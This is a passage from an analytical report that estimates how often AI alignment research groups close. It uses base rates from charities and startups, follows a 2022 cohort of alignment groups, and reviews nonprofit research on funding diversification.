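| All US tax-exempt organizations | 2004–2014 | Left the IRS register | All | About 3%, or 2% without old backlog | Nonprofit Quarterly |
| New York AIDS organizations | 1981–2002 | Closed, excluding mergers | Up to 21 | About 3.4% | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Those relying on private donors | 1981–2002 | Closed, excluding mergers | Up to 21 | About 5% | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
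| US foreign aid nonprofits | 1984–2003 | Left the aid agency's register | At least 18 months | 3% to over 8% | Nunnenkamp and colleagues |

Most grant-funded research groups with 2 to 30 paid staff are charities, but they are much younger than the typical charity, so the closure rate for all charities is an imperfect base rate for them. In Nonprofit Quarterly's data, the median age was 20 years, and only a fifth of organizations were five or younger.

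A fast-growing field has far more young organizations than that. If the number of groups grows by a share g each year and a share h of them close, the share under five years old settles at

1 − ((1 − h) / (1 + g))^5

By McAleese's estimates, the alignment field grows by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, if 6 percent of groups close each year, about 70 percent of groups would be under five years old. With the same closure rate and no growth, only 27 percent would be.

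The charity closure rate can be roughly adjusted for age. Businesses in their first five years close about three times as often as those over 20. If young nonprofits also close three times as often as the rest, and make up a fifth of all nonprofits, then an overall closure rate of 1 to 2 percent implies about 2 to 4 percent for the young ones and about 1 percent for the others.

Even the adjusted rate is probably too low for a group with salaries to pay. Organizations that had less than $25,000 in assets, or were too small to report any, made up 89 percent of the deaths in Nonprofit Quarterly's data, and most of the births. A volunteer group can keep meeting through a year in which it raises nothing, but the five researchers can't work unpaid for that long.

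Harrison and Laincz found that larger charities close less often than smaller ones of the same age. A budget of $1 million is large for a charity, so the five researchers' group should benefit from its size. But large charities usually have savings or several sources of income, and this group has neither, so its size probably protects it much less than it would protect a hospital.

The remaining comparisons are organizations with paid staff and outside funding, preferably in a new field. Seed-funded startups closed at a rate of 6 percent a year in their first four years. AIDS organizations with private donors closed at about 5 percent a year over a longer period, and perhaps 6 or 7 percent when young. Aid nonprofits left their register at 3 to 8 percent a year. The similarity of these rates is encouraging because the groups have little else in common, but three rough figures could be close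 by chance.

### The objection that nothing fits

An alignment researcher could object that none of these comparisons is any good. Alignment groups sell nothing, hire from a tiny pool of specialists and work in a field that grows by about a fifth every year. Even precise closure rates for AIDS clinics or software startups may therefore be a poor guide to how often alignment groups close.

Alignment organizations' lack of sales probably affects when they close more than how many close. It is a good reason to distrust the business figures, but most charities don't depend on sales either, and many startups have none for years.

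The scarcity of specialists is a more serious difference, because a well-funded group can still close if its researchers leave for AI companies. Startups have some of the same problem, but a founder's shares are a reason to stay that a nonprofit director doesn't have. This difference should make alignment groups close more often than the comparisons suggest.

Growth in alignment funding, by contrast, makes closure less likely for now. Harrison and Oxley's figures imply that the number of US nonprofits grows by only about 3 percent a year. When funding grows much faster than that, a mediocre group can often find funding for another year. The AIDS figures cover both a boom and the slowdown in new organizations that followed in the early 1990s. An alignment group today should therefore be somewhat less likely to close than the AIDS organizations were on average, but that advantage could disappear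 if funding stopped growing.

The objection is a good reason to use a wide range and to revise it once the field has better data of its own, but not to go without a base rate. Without one, people tend to judge turnover by a few famous closures.

### A reasonable range

For grant-funded research groups under five years old, a closure rate of 4 to 10 percent a year seems defensible, with 6 percent as a best guess. The 4 percent figure is the highest age-adjusted rate for charities. The upper limit of 10 percent is below the rate for new businesses but high enough to account for groups that lose their researchers or their only funder. At these rates, 59 to 82 percent of groups would survive five years.

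The estimated closure rate for older groups is about 2 to 6 percent a year, with a best guess of 3 or 4 percent. The charity figures would justify a lower estimate, but they mostly describe organizations that have lasted many times longer than their first grants. A seven-year-old alignment group may have had its funding renewed only two or three times, and venture capitalists' behavior suggests that funders can lose patience at about that age.

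Both ranges cover only groups that stop operating, so mergers and changes of purpose must be counted separately. The ranges also apply only to groups that have paid staff and have received at least one substantial grant. Projects that never reach that stage end much more often, as did the startups Yang and Aldrich studied.

Suppose a field has 70 groups, 50 of them under five years old. The ranges imply between two and six closures a year, and the best guesses imply about four. If four is the true average and closures are independent, chance alone will produce no more than one closure in about 9 years out of 100, and at least eight in about 5 out of 100. Closures won't be fully independent if many groups share a funder, so years with very few or very many closures should be more common than that. A single year with eight closures would be weak evidence that something had gone wrong with the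 research, but several such years in a row would be hard to explain by the groups' youth and bad luck.

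## How many alignment groups have closed

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has the best public data on alignment groups. McAleese's table lists 69 technical groups, with a founding year and a staff estimate for each. It has 70 rows because Apart Research appears twice. The table gives a closure year for only three groups: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and New York University's Alignment Research Group, all in 2024.

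### A first count

The number of years each group was at risk of closing is its closure year, or 2025 if it has no closure year, minus its founding year.

| Founded | Groups | Organization-years | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 5 | 83 | 2 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 | 67 | 0 |
| 2020–2021 | 12 | 51 | 0 |
| 2022 | 14 | 41 | 1 |
| 2023–2025 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 277 | 3 |

Three closures in 277 organization-years is a rate of 1.1 percent a year, about the same as for American charities in general. If closures are independent, the 95 percent interval is 0.6 to 8.8 expected closures, or 0.2 to 3.2 percent a year. A true rate of 5 percent would have produced about 14 closures, and 10 percent about 28. The ranges of closure rates at comparable organizations, which are higher for groups under five years old, imply between 9 and 24 closures.

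These figures probably miss small alignment groups that closed young, because hardly anyone in the field remembers a three-person group that stopped in 2021, whereas everyone remembers MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Groups under five years old account for 192 of the organization-years and one of the closures, a rate of 0.5 percent a year. Older groups account for 85 organization-years and two closures, or 2.4 percent a year. If the figures were complete, established groups would be about five times as likely to close as young ones, which is the opposite of what researchers find for businesses and charities. Alignment groups would also hardly ever close, and Savoie's complaint about weak projects that carry on would apply more strongly to them than to AIM's charities.

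We can check this against McAleese's earlier list, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which named 21 technical groups in September 2022. The 2025 table adds 20 groups that it dates to 2022 or earlier. Three of the original 21 have a closure year, but none of the added 20 do. If the added groups had closed as often as the original ones, the chance of seeing no closures among them would be (18/21)^20, or about 5 percent. They probably show no closures because McAleese found them later, when any that had closed would have been hard to find. However, some were missing from the 2022 list for other reasons. Epoch AI was in that year's table of non-technical groups, and two of the 20 are individual researchers.

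Correcting for left truncation removes the years before September 2022, when McAleese began tracking the groups, and the groups McAleese added later, because nobody was tracking them until then. About 56 organization-years remain, so the same three closures give a rate of 5.4 percent a year, five times the original figure.

Mistakes in the founding years matter much less than forgotten closures. The 2025 table gives 2023 as the opening year of a Prague research group that was already on the 2022 list, and McAleese's two lists give starting years two years apart for the NYU group. If errors like these had added 20 extra organization-years, removing them would raise the uncorrected rate only from 1.1 to 1.2 percent, which is less than one forgotten closure would add.

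### Following the groups listed in 2022

A better method is to take a list published before anyone knew the outcomes and find out what happened to every group on it, because a person choosing groups in 2026 already knows which ones closed.

The 21 technical groups on McAleese's 2022 list are a reasonable starting point. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), published a month earlier, describes 24 approaches to alignment and the people behind them. Seventeen of these belong to groups that McAleese also listed. Two more belong to established organizations, Ought and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflict between AI systems could cause suffering. The remaining five were two researchers who each had a few collaborators, an informal team, a single research project and one person's summer project. Leaving out those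 five and adding the two organizations to McAleese's 21 groups gives a cohort of 23.

| Type of group | Still working | Changed purpose | Closed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofits (8) | Alignment Research Center, Apart Research, Center for AI Safety, Center on Long-Term Risk, FAR.AI, Redwood Research | MIRI, Ought | None | None |
| University groups (8) | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jacob Steinhardt's group, David Krueger's lab, MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Prague's Alignment of Complex Systems group | None | Future of Humanity Institute, NYU's Alignment Research Group | None |
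| Companies and company teams (7) | Aligned AI, Anthropic, Conjecture, GoodAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None | None | Encultured AI |
| Total (23) | 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The evidence that these 18 groups are still working comes mostly from listings. Fifteen were on a public map of the AI safety field last updated in March 2026. The other three were in McAleese's table six months earlier, although Carnegie Mellon's lab appears there only under the name of its director, Vincent Conitzer. There is better evidence for a few groups, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which replaced its executive director in January 2025, then published plans for 2026 and asked donors for $400,000 to complete its budget.

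Being on the map is weak evidence that a group is still active, because a closed group can stay there until someone reports it. In March 2026 the map still described Ought as a research lab, more than two years after most of its staff had moved to Elicit. The map lists discontinued projects in a "graveyard", which is more useful than deleting them, as most directories do. But the map also covers blogs, podcasts, courses and funders, so anyone counting closures would have to pick out the research groups. To calculate a closure rate, they would also need founding dates for the groups that are still open.

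Conjecture's status is the least certain of the 18. Connor Leahy, who founded the alignment company and led it until 2026, is now US director of the advocacy group ControlAI. Companies often survive the loss of a founder, but Conjecture had only about ten people in McAleese's 2025 table.

It is less clear whether Encultured AI has closed. It had about three people when it announced itself in August 2022 and planned to use a video game to study the ways many AI systems might fail to coordinate. It is still on *List of AI safety organizations*, which is undated but must be from 2023 or later because it includes Apollo Research. McAleese's 2025 tables and the 2026 map both omit it. Encultured may have closed or gone into another business, but absence from a list proves little, because ALTER, an Israeli research nonprofit, is also missing from McAleese's 2025 tables but was on the map in 2026.

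### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute is the only group in the cohort whose closure nobody disputes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the writer and entrepreneur James Martin. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), it began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and some hires had to satisfy outside faculty members on appointment panels.

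The institute therefore survived the problems that the usual theories predict for a young group with one main donor. It turned to AI around 2011, when it held its first conference on the subject and began hiring technical AI safety researchers. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

The Future of Humanity Institute was legally housed in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and the two increasingly clashed over administration. According to the institute, the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This is the institute's side of the dispute, and Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

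A hiring freeze can close an organization slowly. If an institute of 20 people loses a fifth of its staff each year and can't replace them, it will have about eight left after four years. Thomas and Eli guessed that the real institute still had about 20 people in August 2022, two years into the freeze. Any count of closures has to date its end to 2024, but a donor who wanted to fund more of its research would have had trouble doing so from 2020.

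The institute's slow closure also gave people time to move. Stuart Armstrong, a technical researcher hired in the early 2010s, started Aligned AI in February 2022, and McAleese's list that September included both Aligned AI and the institute he had left. Owain Evans, who led the institute's 2021 paper on AI systems that do not lie, now runs the nonprofit Truthful AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute and left in 2021, has about 40 people in McAleese's 2025 table, more than the institute had when Thomas and Eli described it.

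The closure doesn't deserve credit for all of this. Sandberg describes the institute as a greenhouse that took up neglected topics early and let them go once other people were working on them, so some of these groups would probably have left anyway. The institute also brought together philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists who now work in different places, and a list of successors doesn't show that loss.

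David Krueger's lab moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, so a university group doesn't have to end when it leaves its university. Krueger could move because a professor's lab is mostly the professor and some students. An institute with 20 staff on university contracts can't follow its director so easily, even if donors are willing to pay.

### Endings that depend on the definition

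McAleese's two tables record MIRI as both a closure and a founding, but it can also count as a survivor. Thomas and Eli counted 11 research staff there in 2022, working on the mathematics of goals and agency. The 2026 map keeps it in the category for conceptual research but describes it as focused on policy and public outreach. Most of the mathematical work has stopped, which matters to a funder of that research, but for a funder who cares about AI risk more broadly, the same organization is now trying another approach. "Change of purpose" is the best description, and counting it as a closure would make the field look less stable than it is.

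Ought, which had about ten employees in 2022, wanted AI systems to reason in steps that people could check. Most of those employees moved to Elicit, which spun out of Ought and sells a research assistant based on their work. Researchers who want to use Ought's ideas can still find the people who developed them, but those people now have customers to satisfy. If Elicit had stayed inside Ought, the change would not have looked like a closure.

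NYU's group has no legal existence apart from the university, so its closing date depends partly on what counts as closing. It could be when Samuel Bowman, the professor who led the group, left for Anthropic, when the last student finished, or when someone took down the website. McAleese gives 2024, but the map still listed the group in March 2026. McAleese's date is probably closer to the truth, since the map was wrong about Ought, but I would not be very surprised if some of the group's work continued after 2024.

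These choices change the rate by a factor of five. Suppose we count each group from the end of September 2022. We count surviving groups up to the last list that included them, and if we know only the year a group ended, we use the middle of that year. The cohort then has about 67 organization-years, or 69 if NYU's group was still open in 2026.

| What counts as an ending | Endings | Organization-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
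|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute only | 1 | 69 | 1.4% | Under 0.1% to 8.1% |
| Both closures | 2 | 67 | 3.0% | 0.4% to 10.8% |
| Closures and changes of purpose | 4 | 67 | 6.0% | 1.6% to 15.3% |
| The same, plus Encultured AI | 5 | 67 | 7.5% | 2.4% to 17.4% |

If all 18 survivors were still working in December 2026, the cohort would total about 80 organization-years and these rates would fall by roughly a sixth. The second row is the most comparable to rates for other organizations, because those rates mostly leave out changes of purpose.

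### Why these groups ended

| Cause | Groups in the cohort |
|---|---|
| Conflict with the host institution | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Change of strategy | MIRI, Ought |
| Departure of the leader | NYU's Alignment Research Group (probably) |
| Lack of money | None |
| Completed mission | None |

Surprisingly, none of the four ran out of money. McAleese published the 2022 list less than two months before FTX collapsed, so the groups on it went through the field's worst funding shock. All eight independent nonprofits survived it, although two later changed their purpose. This is evidence that reliance on a few donors is not the main cause of closures, at least among well-known groups.

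The evidence is limited because the eight nonprofits supply only about 23 organization-years. Since none of them closed, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the closure rate at three divided by the number of organization-years, or 13 percent a year. The eight also include some of the groups that funders liked best, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which have since received some of the largest grants in the field. A little-known group with the same funder might have had less help after 2022.

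Lack of money ended some organizations outside the cohort, including the Center for AI Policy, and contributed to the indefinite pause of AI Safety Support. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning researchers to move into AI safety, also announced that it would close after holding one-on-one calls until June 2025. One commenter thought it had been doing a good job in a niche nobody else filled, and wished funders explained their rejections. All three organizations worked on advocacy or on helping the field grow, so none was an alignment group. Donors may find it easier to drop that sort of work than research, but we can't conclude that from three cases that became known because people wrote about them.

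Older and younger groups in the cohort ended or changed their original work at about the same rate, so the cohort also doesn't support the view that youth and small size cause closures. Nine of the 23 groups were over five years old in September 2022, and two of those (22 percent), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, have ended their original work. Of the 14 younger groups, NYU's closed and Ought changed its purpose. Counting Encultured, whose fate is unclear, the share is 21 percent.

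Contrary to what one might expect, the smaller groups seem to have survived more often than the larger ones. McAleese listed seven of the groups as having five or fewer researchers in 2022. Six of those were still working when last listed, and the seventh is Encultured. The four groups that clearly ended had between eight and about 20 people.

But the cohort is a poor test of both ideas. A small group had to impress someone to get on either list in 2022. The youngest groups had only just received their first money, and many were in the honeymoon period that follows a first grant for much of the time since. Larger and older groups can also end in more ways that people write about. The cohort is therefore weak evidence that a small group, such as the five researchers studying deception, is safe.

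### Teams inside companies

OpenAI is in the cohort as one surviving group, which hides a lot of turnover within the company. It disbanded an alignment team in 2024, and roughly half of its AI safety researchers left that year. Counting that team as a separate group would raise the number of closures in the cohort from two to three, and the closure rate from 3 percent a year to between 4 and 5 percent.

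In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams, less than a year and a half after announcing the team. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so it probably should not count as an alignment research group, even though people mention its end when they worry about turnover.

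In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. By August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

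There is no good way to calculate a closure rate for alignment teams inside companies. A company can start three teams in a year and merge them the next without anyone losing a job, or keep a team's name after most of its researchers have left. The number of people working on alignment and what they publish would be better evidence of whether the research continues. The base rates for nonprofits and startups don't apply to these teams, because when a company closes a team, the staff usually still have an employer.

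### Groups that merge

An alignment group can also disappear from the count because it is doing well. Timaeus, which opened in 2023, studies how training data shape the behavior of AI models and had eight people in McAleese's 2025 table. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team announced a new nonprofit called Resolution, originally named Sequent. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

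Timaeus's head of research and other senior staff are on Resolution's founding team. They joined partly because they expected the two groups' work to fit together. Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, while the institute's research on supervising AI systems might show what to aim for. Resolution plans to let research directors run their own areas, so Timaeus's approach could survive largely intact inside it. If Timaeus is missing from the next list, someone could easily record only the closure of a three-year-old group.

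The UK institute still exists, but its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is leading the new organization's research. A funder who admired the institute's alignment work would have to find out how much of that work continued there. This is more like staff leaving than an organization closing, and no register would record it.

Resolution's founders think a large organization will more easily raise money and pay for the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. They also admit that they may leave fewer experienced researchers for everyone else. If they are right on both points, more small groups may merge or lose their leaders to bigger ones. The number of groups could then fall while the amount of research grows.

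### How this compares with other organizations

Given the groups' ages, closure rates for comparable organizations imply two to six closures in the cohort, with about three as the best guess. Two groups have closed, or three if Encultured turns out to have closed too. If the expected number of closures were 3.4, chance alone would produce two or fewer about a third of the time, so the count doesn't suggest that alignment groups close unusually often or rarely.

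The count is more useful for ruling out extreme claims. Savoie's proposal to close two charities in six implies a rate of 18 percent a year, at which the cohort would have lost about 12 groups. Even five endings would be too few to fit that rate, so funders have clearly not been closing well-known alignment groups nearly that often. Both the roughly 9 percent a year at AIM and the 1 or 2 percent for American charities are still possible. If the rate is 1 or 2 percent, the first count from the 2025 table was nearly right by accident.

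Alignment groups probably close at a higher rate than the cohort's 3 percent a year. A group that opened in 2021 and closed before August 2022 could not be on either list, and obscure groups were less likely to be listed even if they were still open. Seven of the 23 are companies or company teams, and three belong to some of the richest AI developers in the world. Without these three, the closure rate would be about 3.5 percent.

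Distinguishing a true closure rate of 3 percent a year from one of 6 percent would take about 300 organization-years of data, more than four times what the cohort provides. With that much data and a true rate of 3 percent, one would expect nine closures, and the 95 percent interval would just exclude 6 percent. McAleese's 2025 table has 66 groups without a closure year. Checking on all of them every year, including those that drop off later lists, would provide enough data around 2030.

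## Whether organizations with few funding sources close more often

None of the four alignment groups in the 2022 cohort that ended seems to have run out of money, which is evidence against the view that reliance on a few donors causes most closures. But that cohort included only eight independent nonprofits, and researchers have studied the finances of hundreds of thousands of others. Charities with several types of income seem to close somewhat less often. That finding is about types of income, though, while the worry about alignment groups is mostly about their reliance on a few donors.

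### How researchers measure concentration

Most studies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which two economists developed separately in the 1940s and 1950s to measure concentration in trade and industry. Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang brought it into nonprofit research in 1991 as part of a method for identifying financially vulnerable charities. To calculate it, take each source's share of total income, square the shares and add them up:

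H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A charity that gets 80 percent of its income from donations, 10 percent from fees and 10 percent from interest scores 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. A charity with n equal sources scores 1/n, so a charity with one source scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal sources that would produce the same score. The charity in the example has three sources, but its score is equivalent to having about 1.5 equal ones.

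The score depends on what counts as a source. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) found that studies had used from 3 to 19 sources, depending largely on the data available. In its example, two charities each get half their income from one source. The first gets the rest from two sources, in shares of 49 and 1 percent, and the second gets it from two sources of 25 percent each. Merging the two smaller sources gives both charities a score of 0.50, while counting every source separately gives the first 0.49 and the second 0.375.

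A bigger problem for alignment groups is that these studies count types of income, such as donations or fees, rather than separate funders. Even the most detailed index that Chikoto and colleagues tested, with 13 types, puts direct gifts from individuals and foundations in the same category. A group funded by ten independent foundations therefore gets the same score as a group funded by one. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

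| Where the income comes from | Index by type | Index by donor | Index by independent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foundation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten equal foundations that decide separately | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten equal foundations that all follow one adviser | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Half grants and half fees, all from one company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An index by independent decision would best match the worry about alignment groups, but published research nearly always uses an index by type.

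For the alignment field as a whole, Manifund's figures give a rough donor concentration index of 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for 2026. That is about as concentrated as a field with two equal funders in 2025 and three in 2026. The index doesn't show how concentrated any one group's income is, because it would be the same if every group had a single funder, as long as each funder gave the same total.

### Why donor concentration is so hard to study

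US charities must use a form called Schedule B to tell the tax authority who gave them $5,000 or more in a year. For most charities the form is confidential, so outside researchers can see how much a charity received in donations but not how many donors it had. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026) were the first to analyze these forms, in *"B" is for "Big Gifts"*. They trained a program to sort donors by name into individuals, companies, foundations and governments, then traced which types of donors supported which types of charities from 2010 to 2023.

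In 2023, gifts of $1 million or more made up at least 70 percent of the money from every type of donor among these reported gifts, but only about 2 percent of the number of gifts from individuals, companies and foundations. Charities as a group therefore depend heavily on a small number of big gifts, though these totals don't show how much a typical charity relies on its largest donor.

The forms also suggest that alignment nonprofits have unusual donors. Science and technology charities received about $9.2 billion in reported gifts in 2023, of which 79 percent came from governments and 15 percent from foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charity over time). Alignment nonprofits get most of their money from foundations. Government agencies and foundations probably stop funding groups for different reasons, so even a good study of science charities might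 not apply to alignment nonprofits.

Duquette and colleagues did not study closure. Someone with access to the same forms could calculate each charity's index by donor and check which charities later stopped filing. This would take a lot of work because charities type their donors' names without tax numbers, so one foundation may appear under several spellings. The electronic forms also cover only about half of filings in 2010, but nearly all by 2023. For now, there is hardly any statistical evidence on whether donor concentration causes closures, and the studies of income types are an imperfect substitute.

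### Types of income and the closure rate

The largest study of closure itself is the one by Lu and colleagues, who followed 272,729 US charities between 2005 and 2015. They used a Cox model, which estimates the factor by which each characteristic multiplies the closure rate, without assuming anything about how that rate changes over time. They divided income into donations and grants, fees for services, investment income, and everything else, then turned the index into a diversification score:

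D = (1 − H) / (1 − 1/4)

Lu and colleagues found that charities with equal amounts of all four types of income had a closure rate about 40 percent lower than otherwise similar charities with only one type.

Few charities could make such a large change. The average score was 0.34, which is what a charity gets if 85 percent of its income is of one type and 15 percent is of another. A score of 0.34 rather than 0 is associated with a closure rate about 16 percent lower. If the same were true of young alignment groups, a closure rate of 6 percent a year would fall to about 5 percent. This improvement would be worthwhile, but much smaller than people might expect from the donor view.

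To raise their score to 0.34, the five researchers would have to earn 15 percent of their income from something other than gifts and grants, perhaps by testing AI models for companies. Getting money from more foundations would leave their score at 0, and so would a government grant, because gifts and government grants are in the same category in the data.

Lu and colleagues call their result a correlation. A well-run charity may find it easier both to stay open and to attract different types of income, and a failing one may lose its smaller sources before it closes. Lu and colleagues used figures from earlier years to reduce the effect of such losses, but a long decline could still affect the result.

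Lu and colleagues also found that charities that got a larger share of their income from investments closed more often, even though a charity needs savings to have investments. They suggest that this income may weaken the pressure to control costs. Possibly, too, a charity that has nearly stopped work keeps earning interest after its donations stop, in which case investment income would partly be a sign of dormancy.

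Smaller studies disagree. Lu and colleagues cite Wolfgang Bielefeld, who found in 1994 that closed nonprofits had had fewer types of income than surviving ones, and a Montreal study whose results also supported diversification. But Hager found in 2001 that diversification helped predict closure only for certain kinds of arts organizations, and Edward Walker and John McCarthy found no significant benefit for community-based organizations in 2010. The type of income may also matter. In Lu and colleagues' data, charities that earned most of their income from fees closed about 6 percent less often, but in 2004 Hager, Galaskiewicz and Larson found no clear effect of fees.

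### Steady income and survival

Many more studies look at whether diversification makes income steadier. The best-known is a 2009 study by Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review summarizes. They used tax data on almost 300,000 nonprofits from 1991 to 2003 and found that income fluctuated less when nonprofits relied more equally on several types of income. Stater gives the example of universities, which can fall back on tuition when their endowments lose value. But size mattered more than the mix of income.

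Steady income is a poor guide to whether a grant-funded group is at risk of closing. Suppose a foundation gives the five researchers three years of funding in one payment. Their income jumps and then falls to zero for two years, but they can pay every salary throughout. Another group gets the same amount every year from a donor who decides each December whether to continue. Its income is steady until the donor stops giving and the group has to close.

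The result is also uncertain. Chikoto and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 103,701 nonprofits and found no relationship between how diverse a nonprofit's income was and how steady it was, whether they counted 3, 4, 7 or 13 types of income. Among nonprofits that relied on several forms of investment income, those with more diverse income by the 13-type measure had less steady income.

*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue* (Mayer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found that the effect of adding a new type of income depends on what it replaces. Replacing fees with donations made income steadier but lower on average, while replacing investment income with donations made it steadier and higher. Neither case describes an alignment group, which would usually start with donations and add fees.

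In 2019, Hung and Hager combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found a small positive relationship between revenue diversification and financial health, which was weaker in US studies. Their measures of financial health included growth, volatility and assets as well as survival, so the combined result does not estimate the effect on closures. In an article for Nonprofit Quarterly, they told managers that the findings were "messy and conflicting" and that the arguments for and against diversifying were about even. Some studies have found that diversification does harm. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, for example, used data on 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification made their finances worse.

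### The case for relying on one source

William Foster, a partner at the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, argues that an organization grows by becoming very good at raising one type of money. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that 90 percent of the nonprofits that reach $50 million get 90 percent of their money from a single source, such as government funding or public donations. But this figure covers only nonprofits that grew large, so it is open to survivorship bias. We would also need to know how many nonprofits with equally concentrated income stayed small or closed.

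Chikoto and colleagues provide better evidence, because most of their nonprofits never became large. When they counted 7 or 13 types of income, nonprofits with fully diversified income grew about 7 or 8 percentage points less over five years than those with only one type. Among nonprofits that relied on several kinds of donations, the gap was about 15 or 16 points. But measuring growth required data from both 1998 and 2003, so nonprofits that closed in between are missing. Concentrated income could help the survivors grow while also causing more closures.

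An alignment group could follow Foster's advice and still look for more donors, since it could specialize in foundation grants and have six foundations. He also agrees that relying entirely on one source is a bad idea, and thinks the first 5 or 10 percent from elsewhere adds the most stability. For a group of five researchers with a budget of $1 million, though, 10 percent pays for only half of one person. That might cover a gap between grants, but the group would still have to close, or nearly close, if its main funder left for good.

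Each new source also takes money and time. Hung and Hager point out that a new type of income may at first cost more than it brings in, and that some government grants don't pay the full cost of the work. If each funder required two weeks of applications and reports a year, ten funders would take up 20 weeks, or about 8 percent of a five-person group's working time. Lu and colleagues found that charities closed more often if they spent either very little or a great deal of their budget on fundraising, so looking for more money may eventually do more harm than good.

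Income from one source can also reduce income from another, which Hung and Hager call crowd-out. They give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and then feels no need to donate, so the museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 donation. Similarly, smaller donors may assume that an alignment group with a large, public grant from Coefficient Giving has all the money it needs. But fundraising also introduces a group to people outside its usual circle, and Hung and Hager say that nonprofits with more ties to their community tend to last longer, which fits the Toronto results.

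### When several sources fail together

A second funding source helps only if it continues when the first one ends. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) found, using data on about 10,600 US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012, that nonprofits with more diverse income had steadier income before the 2008 recession. Choi concludes that this benefit disappeared during the recession, because a downturn can reduce donations, fees and investment income at the same time.

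The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Choi's equation includes the normal effect of diversification and a separate term for how the recession changed it. In the main version, that term does not seem to be statistically significant, so the benefit of diversification may not have changed at all. When Choi counted only 2008 and 2009 as the recession, the term was significant, but it appears to cancel only about two-thirds of the normal benefit.

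Choi also kept only nonprofits that reported data in at least seven of the nine years. This leaves out most of those that closed during the recession, so the study can't show whether diversification helped nonprofits survive it.

Nonprofits that got a larger share of their income from government grants had steadier income during the recession, but less steady income before it. Governments often spend more in a downturn, when private donors have less to give. A government grant might therefore help an alignment group through a downturn, even if it made the group's income less steady in ordinary years.

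Shared causes matter just as much for donors of the same type. Suppose a group has two donors, and each has a probability p of stopping in a given year. Let r be the correlation between their decisions, where 0 means that they decide independently and 1 means that they always do the same thing. The chance that both stop is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, a modest correlation removes much of the protection.

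| Correlation between the donors | Both stop | At least one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The chance of losing both donors more than triples if their decisions have a correlation of 0.25 instead of being independent. Whether this makes the group more likely to close depends on whether it could survive losing half its income. If it could continue with a smaller staff, independent donors are safer. If losing either donor would force it to close, it is almost twice as likely to close with two independent donors as with one, and donors who always made the same decision would be safer. Savings help because a group that can survive for a year on half its income has time to find another donor.

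Adding donors doesn't reduce a risk they all share. Suppose that in 3 percent of years a crash in AI shares makes every donor stop, and that each donor's total chance of stopping is still 10 percent a year. With two donors, the chance of losing all funding is 3.5 percent a year. With five it is 3.0 percent, and more donors exposed to the same crash can't lower it further. If the five had no shared risk, the chance would be only 0.001 percent. A sixth donor whose money has nothing to do with AI would therefore help more than several whose money does.

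### What happened when MacArthur left nuclear security

A donor's departure can give better evidence about cause and effect than the statistical studies do. The collapse of FTX was a natural experiment, because any extra closures among its grantees would probably be due to the lost money rather than their own faults. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security was another.

The MacArthur Foundation had supported research and advocacy on nuclear risks since the 1980s, but in 2021 it announced that it would stop. A review had concluded that its current program would not reach its goals in time, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. MacArthur was therefore judging the whole program rather than the performance of individual grantees.

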